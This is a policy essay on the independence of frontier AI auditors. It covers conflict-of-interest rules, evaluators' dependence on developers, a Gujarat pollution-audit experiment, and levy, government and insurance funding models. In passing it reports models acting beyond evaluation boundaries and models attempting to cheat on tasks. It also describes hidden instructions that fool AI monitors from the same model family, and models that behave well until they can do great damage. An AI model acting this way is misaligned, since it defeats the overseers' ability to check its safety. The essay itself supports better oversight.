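Brundage and colleagues adapt many of these rules to frontier AI. They want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client and to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. They also recommend public registers of conflicts, disclosure of financial and advisory ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between audit firms and AI developers, in either direction. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, includes some similar rules.

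The proposed rules on shares are stricter for lead auditors than for the rest of the team. A lead auditor should own no direct stake in the developer and should disclose indirect ones, such as an index fund that holds its shares. Other team members may hold shares but must disclose them. Many AI experts own stock in the companies they might audit, so excluding all shareholders could leave too few qualified people. Former employees of a private company may also find its shares hard to sell.

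Brundage and colleagues propose a similar compromise for people who have recently left a developer. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, these people could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a nominal lead auditor might then sign work that a subcontractor had done, and suggest that a personal signature could help. They want auditors to justify any departure from normal independence rules and disclose it prominently.

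Limits on fee dependence are harder to adapt. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically limit the share from one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but that AI may need a higher limit. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fee would need at least seven of them to keep each one's share below 15%. A firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees and did no other work would get 16.7% of its income from each.

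A smaller specialist would have more difficulty. If it charged two developers $3 million each, it would need $20 million in total fees to keep each developer's share within a 15% limit, so it would have to earn $14 million elsewhere. It could do this by auditing smaller AI companies. Taking on consulting instead might make it less dependent on the two developers but create another conflict of interest. A global accounting firm could easily meet the same limit, even if one of its partners depended on a single developer for most of her work.

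A rigid 15% limit could therefore exclude the specialists best able to understand the models and leave more of the market to large firms. For the first few years, it would be better to let an auditor exceed 15% only if it disclosed the percentage and had an outside expert review its work before signing. This resembles IESBA's approach, but the reviewer would need AI safety expertise and no close ties to the developer, and such people are also scarce.

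The table compares the main safeguards with section 10(d) of the text from the Illinois General Assembly.

| Safeguard | Threats it mainly reduces | In the Illinois clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | Self-interest | Yes, between the developer and the audit firm; individuals not clearly covered |
| Ban on pay tied to results | Self-interest | Yes |
| Limits on consulting | Self-review, self-interest, advocacy | No |
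| Limit on fee dependence | Self-interest, intimidation | No |
| Rotation of partners or firms | Familiarity; firm rotation also reduces self-interest | No |
| Cooling-off periods | Familiarity, self-interest, self-review | No |
| Independent committee that hires the auditor | Intimidation | No |
| Named staff and a signed report | Self-interest, by putting personal reputations at stake | Yes |
| Review by an uninvolved auditor | Familiarity, self-interest | Not expressly |
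| Disclosure of conflicts | Any of the five, if readers can act on it | Partly: personal conflicts and the firm's procedures, but not its other contracts or fees |

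## Ties in AI auditing that money rules miss

The accountants' safeguards deal mainly with shares, fees and consulting contracts. Few organisations can audit an AI developer, and most of them depend on developers in ways those safeguards don't cover. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but needs their permission to test an unreleased model.

### Who could do the work now

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

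The specialists, most of them nonprofits, know frontier models best. One of them, METR, is funded mainly by donations. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies but accepts free use of the companies' models.

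Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, so Apollo generally charges market rates. It refuses pay that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and it refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It also has contracts to develop biological tests for the European Commission and the US government.

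Accounting and consulting firms have much more experience sampling records and documenting their work, but less experience testing frontier models. They may also sell the developer other services. Security firms know how attackers break into systems. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named one such firm, Pattern Labs, as one of the outside testers of its o3 model.

Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, CNBC reports. Its investors will presumably want it to keep finding customers.

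Government institutes don't need fees from developers, but they may still need developers to cooperate. The US AI Safety Institute first got access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models through voluntary agreements in 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

| Type | Main funding | Strongest skills | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators | Donations, government contracts, some client fees | Testing frontier models | Small staffs that rely on developers for access |
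| Accounting and consulting firms | Client fees | Audit procedure, records, internal controls | Other business with developers |
| Security firms | Client fees | Finding ways into systems | May know little about model behaviour or governance |
| New companies | Investors and customers | Building new tests and tools | Pressure to grow, short track record |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Public-interest research, national security | Voluntary access, changing political priorities |

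Testers also have to contain the models they test. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of evaluations run by two outside partners. It blamed a combination of the test setups, the controls and the models' growing abilities.

### Whom the signatories have hired

The White House accord doesn't name any auditors, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. At least two of the six signatories have announced outside partners, but it is less clear whom Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will use.

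Anthropic announced in mid-September, before the accord, that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The evaluators will have access like an employee's, and will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work directly. NPR found that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that the companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases.

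If "financial interest" is read narrowly to mean ownership, that second contract would not be a problem under the Illinois Act, because Accenture can profit from the contract without owning any of Anthropic. But Accenture earns money when businesses adopt Anthropic's tools, and a harsh report could make those tools harder to sell.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

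- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix faults.

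OpenAI says this work supports its commitments under the accord. Apollo and METR come closest to what the accord describes, because they will check whether safeguards and monitoring work. Goodfire's role resembles consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. None of the four has announced an audit of OpenAI's controls as a whole.

### Permission to test the next model

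METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. For the other three, METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, without any company's involvement. An evaluator can test a closed model as a customer after its release, but that is too late to delay the release.

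Developers also set the timetable for testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

An AI developer and its auditor can also bargain over publication. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at the team's request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

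METR got better terms for its study of AI agents inside four companies. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could leave the study without public notice until they approved the use of their information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected this design and some later decisions. It had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

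A careful auditor should leave out claims it can't support, but readers cannot tell whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, and it has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic. But a developer can punish an evaluator without cancelling a contract by giving the next model to someone else, and a ban on financial interests doesn't prevent that.

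Evaluators also need the developer's staff to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to working with evaluators. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, but employees may become more cautious either way.

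### Careers and unsold shares

An evaluator needs people who understand how developers train and test models, and developers want to hire the same people. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's head, has explained that METR must compete directly with developers for staff, even though it takes no payment from them for evaluations. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies. Good pay makes a developer's job offer less tempting, but this comparison covers only base salary and leaves out shares, which can be worth much more.

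A cooling-off period would delay an evaluator's move to a developer, but she could still hope for a job there and stay on good terms with the company.

People who have left a developer may still own shares in it. In an invented example, a lead auditor earns $250,000 a year and holds $2 million of shares in the private company she audits, her former employer. If a critical report lowered the value of the shares by 10%, she would lose $200,000, most of a year's pay. She may be willing to sell but unable to, because private companies' shares have no public market and a holder often has to wait for a sale that the company arranges or approves. The company she audits would then influence when she gets her money.

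Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. This is simpler than judging how much a shareholding matters, and Apollo can do it if enough of its other staff have the right skills. Pledging the shares to charity would only partly remove the conflict, since the auditor may still care a good deal about how much the charity receives.

The problem should shrink if developers list their shares on a stock exchange, because an audit firm could then require new recruits to sell any shares they hold. But former employees often have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to list (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

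### Shared offices, friends and donors

METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. It added that some people directly involved in one evaluation had "close personal relationships" with staff at AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project requires against possible bias, according to NPR.

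Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. He is probably right, and excluding everyone with a friend at a developer would leave few auditors. But an audit firm can usually find a lead auditor whose spouse or housemate doesn't work for the client.

The people designing the auditing system have similar backgrounds. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, spent seven years at OpenAI before founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits but doesn't conduct them. His experience is valuable, and he has used it to argue for stricter scrutiny of his former employer.

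Some donors support several organisations in the field. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup programme Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI. AVERI's other funders include Fathom, which helped draft the FRONTIER Act, and Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for work on AI evaluation and expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million. AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of AI companies, whereas METR would refuse donations from current employees.

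When an evaluator, a standards institute and an advocacy group share a donor, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Funding several groups that work on the same problem is not improper, but the donor may also own shares in a developer. A ban that covers only the auditor's own holdings would not reveal that.

### The dispute over effective altruism

Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump administration officials were sceptical of the best-qualified groups because of their ideological leanings. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good. Eastland says its supporters generally favour slowing AI development because they fear it could lead to human extinction. Before the September accord, these ties had threatened to rule out third-party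 evaluation altogether.

The officials feared that an evaluator who expects catastrophe would be too harsh rather than too lenient, and a rule about shares or fees would not address that. The concern is reasonable in principle, because beliefs affect how people read ambiguous evidence. It applies equally to an evaluator who thinks fears about AI are overblown. But a legislature could hardly ban opinions about the future the way it can ban shareholdings, and if it tried, it would lose many of the people who have studied these risks.

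David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Evaluators concede part of this, and METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain the results can be. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published both figures and told readers not to treat either as robust, which is some evidence against the charge of pseudoscience.

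Evaluators have responded by defending the usefulness of their evidence and disclosing more about themselves. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, though he found it hard to say when they are sufficient. METR names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, and funds with links to effective altruism, such as Longview Philanthropy. Some evaluators also met with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the administration endorsed outside evaluation in the accord.

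Mixed audit teams might do more than disclosure, which will not persuade a reader who distrusts the whole movement. Brundage suggested to Kahn that an audit could combine people from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity firm, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. Members of such a team would be less likely to share one set of friends or assumptions, and a conclusion they all signed would be harder to dismiss.

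### AEF-1 and SecureBio's policy

Evaluators helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for their own work, which sets "minimum operating conditions" for an evaluation. The Forum planned a new standard for independent evaluations for its launch event, where the speakers included staff of METR, SecureBio, Transluce and AVERI. Several organisations have since adopted AEF-1. SecureBio, one of its developers, explains in its own policy how it meets each of the standard's five parts.

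**Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the public release, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do if someone got around them. It must tell readers which versions it had and whether its access was inadequate.

Enough time is the hardest thing for an evaluator to secure. According to NPR, AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and later to Astra for four business days. Readers of the Astra disclosure can at least see that the time fell far short of 20 days.

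SecureBio discloses whether a company paid it, refuses fees that depend on results, and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work. It also discloses other relevant conflicts, and its earlier work could create one. According to *SecureBio*, a page in an online guide to the safety report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, SecureBio helped develop several of the biological tests that Anthropic used. If SecureBio later judged whether Anthropic's testing was good enough, it would be reviewing tests it had helped build.

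SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports. Developers see the reports before publication so they can identify confidential business information.

SecureBio's reports include the tests it ran, the settings, the results and the dates of access. It has promised to also state which tests it keeps private and which it shares with collaborators. That matters because a developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it.

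SecureBio withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Developers may not use redactions to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio must say whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. These rules are stricter than the Illinois Act, which leaves redactions to the developer.

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in some ways. It keeps a "holdout" set of questions that it doesn't share with anyone. A model that does much better on the shared questions than the holdout set may have seen the shared ones during training. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that the company can't quote SecureBio's findings out of context.

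In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity to test the model and looks forward to more such work. It also reports that, after release to a limited group, the model refused only 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio was evidently willing to publish an unwelcome result despite its gratitude for access. A harder test of independence will be whether an evaluator turns down an assignment when the access is too poor, because AEF-1's disclosure rules cannot give it more time.

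Developers are also writing guidance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design evaluations and is meant to inform emerging standards. OpenAI knows a lot about how tests of its models go wrong, but it would also benefit from standards that its models can pass easily.

### When the auditor uses the developer's AI

People can't read millions of conversation logs, so auditors will probably use AI to search them. METR already uses free access to developers' models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An auditor that uses the developer's own model saves money, but it then relies on the company it is auditing to supply one of its main tools. If it runs the model on the developer's servers, the developer may also learn from its queries what the auditor is looking for.

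An auditor's AI model may share the blind spots of the system it audits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites research showing that models prefer text like their own. It also warns that a hidden instruction that tricks an AI agent will tend to trick a monitor from the same model family.

They express the problem as a correlation, ρ, between the mistakes of the audited system and those of the AI auditor. If each misses a given flaw with probability p, the chance that both miss it is

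**p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)**

Suppose the developer and the auditor each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 4% of flaws get past both of them. At ρ = 0.5 that rises to 12%, and at ρ = 1 it is 20%, because the auditor catches no flaw that the developer missed.

Adding more AI auditors helps less when their mistakes are correlated. If each pair of auditors has the same error correlation ρ, then n auditors are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand auditors are equivalent to fewer than two. Switching to a competitor's model may not solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

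### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors of AI agents grade their independence from 0 to 3 on three scales instead of declaring that they are independent. The first scale is about who controls the auditor, and the third is about who could have altered the evidence:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reviews itself | Nothing, because it is the AI agent's own account |
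| 1 | A second team under the same management | Tampering by the agent, but not by the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation paid by the audited company | Tampering after someone has recorded it |
| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights | Fabrication before anyone records it |

The second scale rates how little technology the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, including the model, its training data, its tools and the computers it runs on. An auditor that uses the same model gets 0. If a human repeats an important check, that check gets 3 because the human shares none of these components.

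An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose an auditor paid by the developer uses the developer's model to search logs that the developer controls. The audit gets 2 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. If people repeat the important checks, the technology grade rises to 3 and the overall grade to 1. Evidence is now the lowest grade, so changing who pays the auditor would not raise the overall grade until someone fixed the logs.

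Evidence can earn a high grade without covering enough. A perfectly secure log of customers' conversations would still have left out the contractors whose conversations Anthropic's filters did not screen. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include whether the observation was complete, what group it came from and what it left out.

In one mathematical model, a conventional internal audit that uses a company team, a second AI agent from the same family and the provider's own logs would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The model assumes that shared causes account for 90% of the AI auditor's misses and that the internal team reports a problem 60% of the time. The figure does not come from real audits, and different assumptions would change it.

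The scales also leave out most of the personal ties. The control grade depends on who appoints and pays the auditor, so it would be the same whether the lead auditor has no connection to the developer or hopes to work there next year. An audit report would need to disclose those ties separately.

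## Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Most independence rules let the developer hire its own auditor and then try to limit the resulting bias. A more direct remedy is to have someone else choose and pay the auditor. Economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors of polluting factories became much more honest once the factories no longer hired them.

### The Gujarat experiment

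In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court because the state government had not stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to have an outside audit every year, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie helped fund the experiment.) An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimneys, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

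Each plant chose and paid its auditor, but the court had added safeguards, some of them stricter than anything in the Illinois Act. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the Board could decertify a firm for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about $800, but a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, a price at which the auditor could hardly have taken all the readings.

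Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
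- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900. Plants in the old system reported paying about $480 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter earned $800, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

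Late in the second year, engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Auditors' reports under the old system were largely false. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention, while the engineers found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The new system cut that gap by roughly 80%, to about five points.

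Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The Board usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants polluting at many times the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from an honest audit. The size of the fall depends on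 a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the high readings were genuine.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the new system got all the parts together, including random assignment, backchecks and the higher fee, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Testing them separately would have required several more groups, and 473 plants were too few for that.

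When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations in the new system relative to the old one. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same moment. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

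Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no backchecks could pocket the extra money. Backchecks would be weak if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would keep winning business. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not cover the cost of taking the readings. This argument rests on reasoning rather than an experimental result, but a legislature that copied only one part of the reform should not count on an 80% improvement.

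Gujarat adopted only some of the tested scheme. In 2015, after the High Court approved the change, the Board began using software that assigns auditors at random, and plants now pay a fixed fee. But 3ie found that in 2019 the Board's officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending engineers to repeat the readings. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. The 80% figure comes from a version that included these backchecks, so it does not show how well the scheme works without them. The experiment did not test a levy on plants either, because the researchers raised the money for the pool.

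AI safety is also harder to check than pollution. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with the legal limit. An AI auditor can repeat a test of whether a filter blocks dangerous requests, but no instrument can measure whether a safety framework is strict enough. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and that the backcheckers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

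### Other ways to choose and pay

There are several ways to change who hires an AI developer's auditor. Under the IVO model, in the last row of the table, the developer still chooses.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Incentive that remains | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy with assignment | A fund or regulator, perhaps by lottery | All developers, through the levy | To please the fund, or to win other business from the developer | Developers gain influence over the fund, or too few auditors qualify |
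| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | To satisfy political superiors, or to get a job at a developer later | Too few experts, or political interference |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, out of the developer's premiums | To sell policies and avoid claims | Insurers exclude or ignore the largest losses |
| Large customers | The customer | The customer | To protect the customer, but not outsiders | Each customer waits for another to pay |
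| Competing IVOs | The developer | The developer | To win repeat business | Developers shop for a lenient IVO |

### A levy and an assigned auditor

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would select and pay their assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for a top company by their estimate. That small share of a company's spending would be a large sum for evaluators, since METR's contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million.

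Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, have both endorsed pooled payment. Siegel-Singh also wants governments to contribute.

An assigned auditor doesn't risk losing the next audit fee when it reports an unwelcome finding, so it has much less reason to soften one. But an auditor that also sells consulting to the developer could still lose that work, so a levy would need to be paired with limits on consulting. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might also do very little unless somebody checks its work.

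The fund's managers also need to be independent. Koivula and Tlaie want a nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from the industry and civil society. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial money, which could get the fund started quickly. But if five companies contributed equally to a voluntary fund, its managers would risk losing 20% of their budget whenever they assigned one of those companies a strict auditor. A compulsory levy would remove that risk.

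Developers may cooperate less with an auditor they did not choose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. This drawback is smaller for an audit meant to inform the public than for one meant to help the company improve. It also applies to the Illinois audit, which is compulsory even though the developer picks the auditor.

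### Government evaluators

A government could employ the auditors itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft safety, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify and a few companies dominated the market. Most of these conditions apply to frontier AI.

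They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check governance and security and run tests that need only a user's access. A government agency is well placed to receive secrets that a developer would hesitate to give a private firm, and it doesn't need the developer as a client.

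The comparison shows how governments organise audits but not which arrangement works best. Stein and colleagues did not measure the regimes' effectiveness directly, but assumed that auditing works well when the type of auditor suits the industry's risks.

Staffing may be the hardest part of government evaluation. By one rough estimate, a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people, while METR has fewer than 50. Governments usually pay much less than AI companies and hire more slowly. Officials can also face pressure from politicians who want a national champion to succeed, or who want to punish a company that has criticised them. Civil-service protections and published methods would help, but an evaluator that is independent of the developer may still be influenced by the government it works for.

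### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in AI Frontiers that the party choosing the auditor should lose money if the audit is wrong. He would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others. The insurer would either assess the developer or hire a specialist to do so.

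An insurer has to pay the claims if it sets the premium too low and loses the client to a competitor if it sets it too high, so it wants an accurate assessment. An auditor hired by the developer may profit from a lenient one. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights, would trigger a fresh assessment. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which Weil says requires no expertise in AI.

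Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on electrical goods. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, which resembles the client-pays model, but Weil thinks this still works because a toaster's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they insist on a safe one. An AI model, however, could help to attack a company that never bought it.

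Insurers may also invest in precautions that no single company would pay for. In an example from a blog post published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood gains from each house made safer. An insurer covering several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that all of them could use. The post's author works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from the policies he recommends.

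### Objections to the insurance plan

Insurers have the weakest incentive to demand precautions where the possible losses are largest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and that its policy pays at most $5 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is $5 million. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $2.5 million to the insurer. If the precaution cost $20 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

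Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could pay, and concedes that for risks on that scale an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep government oversight of the most extreme risks. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes. The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement, in which the operators of all licensed reactors contribute after an accident at any one of them.

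He adds that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment during tests and tighter security against theft, would also make a catastrophe less likely. That is plausible for dangers that cause small accidents first. The argument is much less reassuring about a model that behaves well until it can cause enormous damage, because an insurer would have no early claims to learn from.

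Trout (2024) proposes a government-run scheme to cover AI disasters. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for every training run. The fee would depend on "effective compute", roughly the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The scheme would raise money before a disaster, and its fees would be easier to set because the size of a training run is easier to establish than its risk. But a fee based only on effective compute would charge careful and careless developers the same amount for the same size of run, so the scheme would still need someone to judge safety practices.

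Insurers also have little data. The Financial Times, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Mosaic said the technology was too much of a "black box". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a way to verify their clients' security.

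Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before they had any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Insurers can also charge more when a risk is unclear, which gives a developer a reason to disclose more. These precedents show that insurers will price a new risk, but not that they will price it accurately. The CSIS criticism is mainly about the many businesses that use AI. An insurer covering one of the few frontier developers could afford to study it closely and could require access as a condition of cover.

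The plan also depends on liability law, because a developer has no liability to insure if courts would not hold it responsible for a harm. Koivula and Tlaie similarly argue that insurance will encourage good assessments only if the law clearly assigns responsibility for the harm AI systems cause.

### Large customers

Miles Brundage expects pressure from customers as well as insurers. He thinks large businesses could demand an audit before relying on a model for critical work, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. If a bank hired the auditor itself, it could expect a franker report than the developer would get, just as factory auditors reported more violations when the buyer paid than when the factory did.

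A customer, however, mostly wants to know whether the product will work for its own business, and may not pay to find out whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. Each customer would also prefer that someone else paid for the audit. The easy solution is to ask the developer for a certificate, but then the developer chooses the auditor again, as with SOC 2 reports. Customers could avoid this by hiring one auditor together. Government departments could organise this, since they buy a lot of software.

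### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would let developers choose their auditor and rely on licensing and competition. In the scheme that Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes, the government sets safety outcomes, competing licensed organisations verify whether AI systems meet them, and developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. This separates the company that builds a model from the organisation that tests it and the government that sets the standard. Fathom says it accepts no donations from corporations, so it does not depend on developers for money.

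Several IVOs could keep up with the technology better than a statute could. They could also try different methods at the same time, whereas a single government evaluator might keep a poor one for years. These are good reasons to have more than one verifier, but much weaker reasons to let the developer choose which one to use.

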